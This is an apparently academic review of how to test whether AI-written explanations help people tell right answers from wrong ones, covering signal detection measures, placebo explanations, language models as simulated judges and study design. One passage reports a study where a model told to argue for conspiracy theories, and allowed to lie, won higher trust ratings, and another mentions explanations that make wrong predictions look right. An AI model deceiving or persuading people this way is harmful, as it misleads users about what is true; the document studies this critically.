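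False trust is also a flawed test for persuasion. If a judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, her false trust equals 1 − b however many answers she accepts, so it would be 20% both with explanation A and without it. If she can partly tell them apart, she can lower her false trust just by being more cautious. On a balanced set, Wixted's two participants would score 16% and 34% despite having nearly the same d′.

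None of the differences from the baseline is firmly established. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The gap between right and wrong acceptance was 14.8 points wider with the trace than with the answer alone, but a rough 95% interval runs from −4 to 34 points. With the two-sided explanation, the gap was 14.6 points wider than with the answer alone, and the interval runs from −5 to 34. These intervals treat all judgements as independent, which they aren't, because each person made eight. The increases in right acceptance with the trace and the supporting rationale would each be just significant at the 5% level on their own, but not after a correction for all eight comparisons with the baseline. The experiment is too small to show whether traces inform people.

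Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the supporting rationale, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. The supporting rationale left these participants close to guessing, as an explanation that persuades without informing would. The trace again did at least as well as the two-sided explanation.

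### When people say an explanation helped

People most often said that the supporting rationale had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They least often said this about the trace, which had the highest d′. Palod and colleagues report accuracy separately for judgements in which people said the explanation had helped and those in which they said it hadn't, in enough detail to calculate the underlying acceptance rates.

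| Explanation | Judgements in which people said it helped | Right and wrong answers accepted when it helped | Right and wrong answers accepted when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting rationale | 83.0% | 79% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 73% and 45% | 52% and 50% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 83% and 71% | 32% and 18% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 89% and 84% | 53% and 22% |

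This gives Palod and colleagues' claim about traces some support that the overall rates don't. When people said the trace had helped, they accepted almost everything, right or wrong. The trace group's discrimination came mostly from judgements where people said it hadn't helped. Perhaps they noticed something that looked wrong, or couldn't follow the trace, more often when the answer was wrong. With the two-sided explanation, people discriminated only when they said it had helped.

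Another interpretation is possible because people judged the answer before they rated the explanation. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had just rejected its conclusion. The groups are also small. The two-sided explanation's "didn't help" figures come from only 53 judgements.

It isn't obvious how arguments on both sides inform a judge who can't check either. In the published example, about the integral from the start, the answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying the symmetry trick, without saying that any were made. If objections to wrong answers point to an actual step, a judge might learn from how specific an objection is. She might also catch a contradiction. Si and colleagues tested a similar format, and in their example ChatGPT argued that Neptune does not have more than 13 moons while stating that it has 14.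 Arguments on both sides made their participants less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

### Random highlighting and persuasive prose

A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but carries no information about whether the answer is right. If people do better with it, the improvement must come from something other than its content. Lai and Tan included one in their hotel-review experiment by highlighting randomly chosen words, as many as the real heat map highlighted.

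In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for the real heat map. So highlighting with no real content produced most of the real heat map's benefit.

Lai and Tan thought the remaining difference showed that people had learned something from the highlighted words. People followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews with the real heat map and 73.4% with the random one, a significant difference, and Lai and Tan took this as evidence of an effect beyond placebo. But following the classifier more often isn't the same as knowing when to follow it. Since the classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, its accuracy and the two published figures for each group imply approximate acceptance rates:

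| Highlighting | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 74% | 67% |
| Words with the largest weights | 79% | 74% |

The gap between how often people followed right answers and wrong ones was no wider with the real heat map than with random highlighting. In Lai and Tan's own tests, the gap was statistically significant only with the random highlighting. The real heat map was most likely just more persuasive, perhaps because its darkest words looked more relevant than random ones. A placebo group therefore isn't enough by itself, because an explanation can beat a placebo by persuading more. Only separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers show whether it did.

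Making an explanation's prose more persuasive doesn't reliably make people follow it. Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results didn't match either prediction. They suggest that the extremely persuasive version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, may not have convinced people. The plainest version had the clearest effect on agreement, so removing persuasive language isn't enough to make an explanation safe.

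Explanations also affect how accurate people think the AI is. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who saw the model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. Someone who overestimates the AI's overall accuracy will accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

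### A verdict on each measure

An explanation is purely persuasive if it shifts the judge's criterion without changing her d′. The table shows how such an explanation affects each measure.

| Measure | Effect of pure persuasion | When the measure can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of helpfulness, trust or confidence | Often rise | Never on their own |
| Simulatability | No fixed effect | Never |
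| Agreement, switching, weight of advice | Rise | Only if split by right and wrong answers |
| Accuracy gain, behavioural value | Depends on base rate and payoffs | On a balanced set, if people weren't too cautious to begin with |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | The first rises, the second falls | When read as a pair, against a group without the explanation |
| Right- and wrong-acceptance rates | Both rise | When both are reported, against the same kind of group |
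| d′ | Unchanged | With the same control group and enough judgements |
| Value of the judge's verdicts to an ideal agent | Zero if she has no discrimination | Across a range of payoffs |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | One can fall as the other rises | When read as a pair |

Ratings can favor an explanation that misleads people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. Such a conversation is a harsher test than a rationale beneath an answer, but a designer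 who used these ratings to choose between the two versions of the model would have chosen the one that misled people.

Milder cases support the same conclusion. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw each type separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe research on "adversarial helpfulness", in which an explanation makes a wrong prediction look right. An explanation that does this well will also get high plausibility ratings.

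Simulatability fails for a different reason. It doesn't measure whether the judge accepts an answer or whether the answer is right, so the exam candidate could predict the sign error every time and still accept it.

A low value on Guo and colleagues' measure for an ideal decision-maker can identify an empty explanation before anyone runs an experiment. A high value doesn't show that the explanation informs the judge, because its content may be useful only to someone more capable. For example, a mathematician could use the flawed exam rationale to reject the answer, while the candidate reads the same rationale and accepts the answer. Measuring the value of the judge's own verdicts avoids this problem, because that value depends on what she does. But the verdicts made with explanation B had no value when every correct judgement scored 1, so a single choice of payoffs can make an informative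 explanation look like one that only persuades.

Discrimination loss, reported alone, can make an explanation that persuades without informing look like a success. In the earlier example, the judge followed the AI in 29 of 40 disagreements and had a reliance loss of 17% and a discrimination loss of 67%. Suppose an explanation persuaded her to follow the AI in all 40. An ideal agent forced to follow it equally often would make the same choices, so her discrimination loss would fall to zero even though she had stopped discriminating between cases. The whole shortfall would then count as reliance loss, which would rise to 100%.

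The two scores based on first answers, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, have a similar weakness if someone adds them together. Their sum behaves like r − w and can rise or fall when only the judge's threshold has moved. The scores also don't apply to the exam candidate, who has no first answer.

This leaves the two acceptance rates, and the d′ calculated from them, as the best test for a judge who can't check the answer. Unlike simulatability, they require ground truth. They also can't show how much an ideal decision-maker would have gained, and they apply only to the answers tested.

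### Is persuasion a benefit if the AI is usually right?

A defender of explanation A could reply that it is fine to persuade people to follow a good system. Lai and Tan's participants did far worse than the classifier because they kept overruling it. Anything that made them follow it more often, including random highlighting, made their judgements more accurate.

Signal detection theory supports this reply up to a point. A judge who wants to maximise her correct decisions should set her criterion at

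ln[(1 − b)/b] / d′

With a d′ of 0.5 and a base rate of 87%, the best criterion is −3.8, which means accepting practically every answer. A judge this poor at finding errors shouldn't look for them, so an explanation that lowers her threshold moves her in the right direction. With a base rate of 30%, the same judge's best criterion is +1.7, and she should reject nearly everything. The explanation would then move her in the wrong direction, and she couldn't tell this from its content.

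One alternative is to tell people how accurate the AI is. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw such a statement did slightly better than people who saw the heat map. The statement is also shorter and true, and it can be updated if the system gets worse.

Lai and Tan nevertheless think the heat map leaves people more control over the decision than a claim of high accuracy does, because it influences them less forcefully. The random highlighting counts against this. A person who follows a classifier more often because someone highlighted random words isn't exercising more control than a person who does so because she knows how accurate it has been.

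A better objection is that people don't use the stated accuracy properly. In Lai and Tan's study, participants who were told that the same classifier was only 50% accurate still followed it more often than participants who saw no accuracy statement. The bare percentage also seems to have worked partly as a placebo. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced how often people followed it by about 10 percentage points, to a level that didn't differ significantly from showing no statement. So people can take account of stated accuracy, but the wording matters, and a designer has to test it.

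Even if the judge perfectly understands the AI's overall accuracy, it only helps her set her criterion for accepting answers. It is the same for every answer, so it can't show her which ones to reject. The AI's confidence in each answer can, if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, as it was on the product reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. If the judge decides no better with an explanation than with those two numbers, the explanation has given her a reason to agree without helping her decide when to.

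## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

Acceptance rates usually come from experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) spent about $1,000 on 3,000 human ratings of answers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) obtained about 490,000 predictions from GPT-4o-mini for around $7. A researcher with dozens of explanation methods to compare can't try them all on people. Some of the work described earlier therefore used language models instead. For example, Mayne and colleagues used them as predictors, and Guo and colleagues used one as a simulated auditor.

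*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) proposes using language models at the prototype stage, when designers are still revising their explanations and can't run a new user study for every draft. For this to work, the explanation that is better for people must also score higher when tested with the model, even if the model doesn't react exactly as people do.

### A simulatability test without people

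*ConSim* evaluates *concept-based* explanations of text classifiers. These turn patterns in a classifier's internal activity into concepts a reader can recognise, and show how much each concept contributed to the output. For a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, one concept might appear as the words "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". A language model, called the simulator, has to predict the classifier's outputs. The test has three phases:

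- In the *initial phase*, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, the most important concepts for each class.
- In the *learning phase*, it usually receives 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, the concepts that contributed to each output.
- In the *evaluation phase*, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's output. The classifier is right on half of the texts, as in Hase and Bansal's experiments with people. Control prompts leave out the explanations.

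Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues treated each combination of dataset, classifier and other settings as a ballot that ranks the explanation methods. They then ranked each method by how many others it beat head to head. Non-negative matrix factorization came first overall. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. In a smaller set of experiments, two Gemini models produced almost the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini.

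The researchers did not compare this ranking with one from human participants, and they acknowledge that they have no proof the two would be similar. Agreement among three language models shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on which of them a researcher uses. But all three could differ from people in the same way.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

When the prompts in *ConSim* used the real class names, GPT-4o-mini predicted the classifier's outputs no better with explanations than without them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigated this warning sign with six datasets and four other simulators. It also added two more kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written rationales.

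Their main evidence comes from a prompt that contained only the task description and the class names. The simulator had no information about the classifier, yet it scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 50%. To reach 70%, it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The simulators therefore seem to have classified the texts themselves, often making the same mistakes as the classifier.

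The clearest case was a set of IMDB film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator chose the correct label more than 90% of the time. But whichever prompt they received, the simulators matched the classifier's output on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, which is about chance level.

Explanations made little difference to the simulators' scores. For three of the simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised scores by one to three percentage points. Highlighted words significantly improved the scores of only one of these three, and rationales did not significantly improve any. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

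The quality of the explanation could also make little difference to the simulator's score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's main concept for "dentist" included words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that class. Another method gave "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. The simulator averaged 71.2% with each method. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the simulator would disagree, generally lowered its score.

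Poché, Jourdan and colleagues present the bypass as a hypothesis, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. They point out that explanations helped most on comments labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators were less able to solve the task themselves. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

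*ConSim* had replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent the bypass. The simulator then has to work out what each label means, so an explanation can score well just by revealing the class names. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only named the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. When the prompts used real class names, this explanation made no significant difference.

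They recommend including this empty explanation as a control, choosing tasks that simulators can't easily solve from prior knowledge, using test sets with plenty of classifier errors, and reporting results separately for several simulators.

These precautions make a bypass easier to detect, but they don't make the simulator resemble the judge. A model that can do the integral in the exam problem could reject the flawed rationale because it already has the right answer. Its wrong-acceptance rate would then be a poor estimate of the candidate's. A weaker model might fail the integral as the candidate does, but different arguments might persuade it.

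### Supporting arguments that lowered people's ratings

Palta and colleagues tested whether arguments affect people and models the same way. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose one right and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. For example, one question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against it was that people often share them.

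In each condition, five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after seeing the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Seventeen language models gave 13,600 ratings in total, covering the same conditions and the answers alone. Palta and colleagues took people's ratings of the answers alone from an earlier study. The table shows how average ratings changed when raters saw a supporting argument. The last column is the change for right answers minus the change for wrong ones.

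| Questions | Who rated | Right answers | Wrong answers | Change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.73 |
| Social | OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | −0.62 |
| Social | Other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | −0.40 |
| General knowledge | People | −0.44 | +0.45 | −0.89 |
| General knowledge | OpenAI models | +0.25 | +1.03 | −0.78 |
| General knowledge | Other models | +0.31 | +0.92 | −0.61 |

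Supporting arguments made right answers seem less plausible to people but more plausible to models. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for something obvious, people start to doubt it.

Supporting arguments raised the models' average ratings by about 0.6 but hardly changed people's, so a researcher who tested only models would overestimate how much the arguments make judges more willing to accept answers in general. The researcher would correctly conclude that the arguments reduce the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, but would underestimate the reduction.

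Models better predicted people's reactions to opposing arguments. These arguments lowered people's ratings of right answers by 1.39 points on social questions and 1.08 on general knowledge. Ratings from models made by companies other than OpenAI fell by 1.09 and 1.21 points. Ratings from OpenAI's models fell too far, by about 1.7 points on both, perhaps because these models favour text by GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model.

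Rating an answer as plausible is different from deciding to accept it. Most people can also answer common-sense questions without help, and a supporting argument might not raise the same doubts in an exam candidate who has no idea what the answer is. One group rated the answers alone and another saw the arguments, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

### Predicting whether an argument changes someone's mind

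*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people who had changed their minds on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

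The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had succeeded, kappa here equals the share of successful replies that a model accepted minus the share of unsuccessful replies that it accepted.

The published error rates also allow a signal detection analysis, shown in the table. Here, d′ measures how well a model separates replies that persuaded the poster from replies that didn't, not right answers from wrong ones.

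| Model | Role | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Poster | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.7 | Poster | 38% | 27% | 0.32 | +0.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Poster | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Observer | 24% | 17% | 0.23 | +0.83 |

In the poster's role, the three models were about equally poor at predicting which replies had worked, but they differed greatly in how readily they accepted an argument. When Gemini judged the replies as an outside observer instead (last row), it accepted about 20% of them, down from 80%. All eight models were less likely to accept a reply as observers. A simulated acceptance rate can therefore depend more on the model and the wording of the prompt than on the arguments.

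Models also responded to different features of a reply than people did. This makes it harder to use a model to compare arguments, which a researcher could still do if the model were only too ready to accept every argument. When a reply introduced words that weren't in the original post, people were more likely to change their minds and models were less likely to. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though only about 1% of replies did this. Both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links.

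The models' low agreement with the posters doesn't prove that models are worse than people at predicting someone's reaction, because another person might also find it hard to guess what would change a stranger's mind. But the models agreed with one another considerably more often than with the posters, which weakens the case for treating agreement among simulators, as in *ConSim*, as a sign that people would agree too.

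### When simulated rankings can match human ones

Some evidence supports using simulated judges. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated a human study with language models as participants. The study compared causal and counterfactual explanations in familiar and unfamiliar settings. *ConSim* cites the results as highly correlated with human performance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) accepts them as a proof of concept, but points out that they come from one study in one domain, and that reproducing a study's effects isn't the same as ranking several explanations correctly.

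In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained one model to imitate a classifier with the help of explanations and another to imitate it without them, then scored the explanations by the difference in performance. To justify this, they cite earlier work that found such scores correlated positively with people's evaluations of how useful explanations were. Training on the classifier's outputs also makes the simulator rely less on prior knowledge than a prompted model does.

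*Beyond Proxy Metrics* extends the comparison to five human studies and 14 models that can process images as well as text. It also sets out conditions under which a simulated ranking will match the human one. In a simplified version, suppose people score h₁ and h₂ with two explanations, and the simulator's scores differ from theirs by e₁ and e₂. The ranking is certain to be the same if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

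A simulator can be very inaccurate and still be useful for ranking explanations, provided that its errors are about the same for every explanation. For example, suppose people score 60% with one explanation and 64% with another. A simulator that scores 20 points higher than people with both explanations gets 80% and 84%, which is the correct ranking. If it scores 20 points higher with the first and 15 points higher with the second, it gets 80% and 79%, which reverses the ranking.

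This condition is hard to meet, because in many of the human experiments the explanations differed by only a few points. The results on common-sense questions suggest that it can fail, since models reacted much as people did to opposing arguments but not to supporting ones. Hong and Roth's experiment is another reason for caution, because explanations raised language models' scores far more than people's. Their volunteers also weren't typical users, since they were generally interested in AI research and most used language models frequently.

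Results from other tasks also count against substituting language models for people in general. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 participants. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which included a user study in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for people in tests of AI agents. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses simulated users to repeat a human study of reliance, which is closer to the judge's problem.

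### What a simulated judge can measure

If a simulator's decisions improve when it sees an explanation, and the researcher has ruled out leaked labels, then the explanation contains information that at least one reader can use. Simulators are therefore suitable for choosing which explanations to test on people first. A simulator's average payoff also sets a minimum for the rational benchmark.

If the simulator doesn't improve, the explanation may still help people. It may contain information that the simulator didn't use, or it may correct a human weakness that the simulator doesn't have. For example, highlighting the faint shadow on the doctor's X-ray wouldn't help a model that had already detected it.

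Acceptance rates, d′, behavioural value, reliance loss and discrimination loss all depend on what the judge does, so a simulator's scores describe only the simulator. A researcher who claims that an explanation helps people reject wrong answers needs evidence from people, ideally people who know about as much as the intended judges.

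## How should a study be designed to measure this?

For testing whether an AI's written rationales help people like the exam candidate tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the experiment by Palod and colleagues is a good starting point, because most participants couldn't solve the problems and half of the AI's answers were wrong. But it had no placebo rationale and no group that knew how accurate the AI was, and its groups were too small to detect a moderate effect.

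### Four groups

A better study would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups.

| Group | What participants see | Compare with | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | AI answer alone | | |
| Accuracy | Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | Answer group | Effect of knowing how reliable the AI is |
| Placebo | Answer, accuracy and a placebo rationale | Accuracy group | Effect of seeing any rationale |
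| Rationale | Answer, accuracy and the real rationale | Placebo group | Effect of the rationale's content |

The main result is the difference in discrimination between the rationale group and the placebo group. Each participant stays in one group, because people can't forget the stated accuracy or what they learned from earlier rationales.

Random highlighting was an easy placebo to create for the hotel reviews, but a placebo for a written rationale has to read like a real one, so shuffled words would not work. One option is to have a language model write a paragraph about the general method without seeing the AI's answer or solving the problem. For the integral, the paragraph might mention that symmetry and integration by parts often help with such problems. The placebo should match the real rationales in length and tone, or the comparison would partly measure differences in style.

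The placebo and rationale groups also see the AI's accuracy, so that they know everything the accuracy group knows. But an explanation may persuade people partly by making them overestimate the AI's accuracy, and stating the accuracy would weaken that effect. A researcher measuring persuasion in a product that doesn't state its accuracy could withhold the accuracy from both groups and compare them with the answer group.

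### Problems and judges

Half of the AI's answers should be wrong, because a very accurate AI gives judges few errors to catch. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the last experiment, 86 people saw 120 pairs, so the AI was wrong on only nine. Kokje and colleagues suggest that several comparisons involving wrong advice lacked statistical power.

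Nine pairs of faces are also too few to represent the AI's errors in general. In the first experiment, accuracy varied more between pairs than between participants. The exam study therefore needs many problems as well as many participants. Palod and colleagues gave everyone the same four problems and drew another four at random for each person, so their results didn't depend entirely on a small hand-picked set.

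The wrong answers should be mistakes the AI really made, with the explanations it gave for them. If researchers invent the mistakes, they also decide how easy those mistakes are to spot.

Participants should know enough to follow a rationale but not enough to solve the problem. A study can check this by asking people whether they can solve the problem before showing them each AI answer, as Palod and colleagues did. Among their participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for those who thought they might find it with more time and about the same for those who said they couldn't. Combining these groups would mix people who can check the answer with people who can't. The question has to come first because a rationale might change how capable people feel.

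People can misjudge their own ability, so a separate group from the same population should try the problems without AI. The researcher can then drop any problem that this group solves clearly more often than chance. The researcher can also check that participants are able to follow a sample rationale by asking a few questions about it, such as which step justifies a given line. Supervised sessions are safer than online ones because someone at home could paste the problem into another AI system.

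### The judge's own answer

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes *concurrent* advice, which people see with the problem, from *sequential* advice, which they see after giving their own answer. The switch fraction and the two relative reliance scores, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, require sequential advice. The reliance framework of Guo and colleagues also needs people's own answers.

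However, asking for a first answer can change how people respond to advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments immediately, and eight recorded their own first. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group.

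This difference seems to come from response bias. For the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, the published accuracy figures imply how often radiologists agreed with the AI:

| Procedure | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI assessment shown immediately | 96% | 38% | 2.06 |
| Own assessment first | 94% | 34% | 1.97 |

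The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, but discriminated about equally well. With only 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in discrimination.

In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues tried a shortcut. People answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When a participant's final answer matched an AI error, about two thirds of the time they had already made that mistake on their own, so they never saw the AI's answer. This procedure wouldn't work for a study of explanations, because people who made the same mistake as the AI would never see the explanation that might have exposed it.

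The exam candidate's first answer would only be a guess, so the study should show her the AI's answer immediately. If judges are likely to have opinions of their own, the researcher could ask a random half to answer first and measure the effect of asking. The researcher should also record how confident they are in their first answers, because switching to the AI's answer depends partly on the confidence people had before they saw an explanation. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to switch, even after the analysis accounted for whether each answer was right (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

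### Payment and the base rate

Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) recommends telling participants the payoffs and scoring their decisions by the same rule that determines their pay. Only 7 of the 39 studies it assessed clearly did this throughout.

In one example study, people decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed, so they can't work out the best choice. If those who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, the researchers still can't conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

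The study must also tell participants how accurate the AI is on the answers they see. Hullman and colleagues found studies that told participants the AI's accuracy on its test data but showed them a selection on which its accuracy was different. In the exam study, participants should be told that half of the answers are right, even if the AI is normally right 80% of the time.

A sensible judge is more cautious when half of an AI's answers are wrong than when a fifth are, so acceptance rates from a test set balanced between right and wrong answers may not apply in normal use. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier face-matching experiment in which people adjusted their reliance on an AI according to its accuracy, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was.

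The researcher can reduce this problem by adjusting the payoffs. Suppose that in normal use the base rate is b, accepting a right answer earns 1, accepting a wrong one costs c, and rejecting earns 0. An ideal judge accepts when the odds that the answer is right exceed c. Those odds are b/(1 − b) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely she would be to see this evidence if the answer were right than if it were wrong. She therefore accepts when

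likelihood ratio > c(1 − b)/b

On a balanced set, b/(1 − b) equals 1, so the judge would need the same strength of evidence in the study as in normal use if accepting a wrong answer in the study cost c(1 − b)/b. With a base rate of 80% and a cost of 4, this is 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1, so a wrong acceptance should cost as much as a right one earns. Paying a fixed amount for each correct judgement, as Palod and colleagues did, creates the same incentive. If the AI were normally right 90% of the time and c were still 4, the cost in the study should be about 0.44.

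Real judges may not respond to payoffs and base rates in this way. Another group could judge a set with the normal base rate and payoffs to check whether acceptance rates stay roughly the same.

### How many judgements?

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a 10-point difference in discrimination, measured by r − w, between the placebo and rationale groups. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% significance level. If all judgements are independent, each group must judge n right answers and n wrong ones, where

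n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + w₁(1 − w₁) + r₂(1 − r₂) + w₂(1 − w₂)] / δ²

The subscripts refer to the two groups, and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With acceptance rates near 70% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, the terms in the square brackets sum to 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.92. Then n = 7.85 × 0.92/0.01, or about 720. Each group therefore judges about 1,440 answers, which takes 180 people per group if each judges eight.

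Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong answers per group. At these acceptance rates, a study of that size has only about an 18% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The chance reaches 80% only if the true difference is about 27 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,440 judgements per group if half the answers were right, and about 5,600 if 92.5% were right, as in the face-matching experiments.

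Judgements by the same person are not independent. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-Based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind*, show that several models of how people use predictions create links between their decisions on different cases, which violates common assumptions about estimating effects. Some of this dependence cancels out here, because a person who tends to accept everything raises both r and w. But people also differ in how well they discriminate. If their true values of r − w have a standard deviation of s, and each person judges k right and k wrong answers, the number of people needed per group is roughly

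N = 2 × 7.85 × (s² + 0.46/k) / δ²

The table assumes that s is 20 points. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

| Answers judged by each person | People per group | Judgements per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 243 | 1,944 |
| 20 | 135 | 2,700 |
| 40 | 99 | 3,960 |

If each person makes more judgements, a study needs fewer people but more judgements in total. A rationale may expose the error in one problem but not in another, so adding participants can't compensate for having too few problems. Kokje and colleagues accounted for variation among both people and problems by including participants and face pairs as random effects in their statistical models.

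Even a 10-point difference may be optimistic. Suppose judges would accept 54% of wrong answers without rationales, and a fifth of the wrong answers have rationales with a flaw that a high-school graduate could notice. If the rationales led judges to reject every one of those flawed answers, the wrong-acceptance rate would fall by about 11 points. Experts can estimate the share of wrong answers with noticeably flawed rationales before the study. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many independent judgements as detecting a 10-point one.

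Researchers should preregister the main comparison and the sample size, and publish the data. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that preregistration is rare in this field and that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read have openly available data. These are his impressions, not a systematic count.

### What to report

For each group, the report should give both acceptance rates, the difference r − w, and d′, with confidence intervals that account for each participant making several judgements. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, calculated standard errors by resampling whole participants instead of single judgements. The report should also give an interval for the difference between the rationale and placebo groups. An interval from −3 to 17 points would leave open whether the rationales had an effect, so it shouldn't be reported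 as evidence that they had none.

The researcher should also report the payoff under the rule used to pay participants, and the result expected at the normal base rate. For example, reasoning traces and two-sided explanations tied on accuracy in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. If the base rate had been 80% and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 69% with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations.

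Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's payoffs with the best attainable ones. This is simple when half the answers are correct and the stakes are equal. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both earn 0 on average, while a perfect judge earns 0.5 per answer. A judge who accepts a share r of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones earns 0.5(r − w), so r − w is the share of the possible gain that she achieves. People who saw the trace achieved 21%.

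People who couldn't solve the problems couldn't have achieved all of the remaining 79%. The experts' estimate of how many wrong rationales contain noticeable flaws is a fairer guide to what participants could have achieved.

### Tasks without known answers

All of this requires ground truth, which experts don't always agree on. Fogliato and colleagues used X-rays that 10 to 13 radiologists had each labelled, and counted a finding as present if at least half had reported it. The radiologists agreed only weakly, partly because the study favoured difficult images. Random labelling errors make discrimination look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16, and the study needs over 50% more judgements to detect the same true difference between groups.

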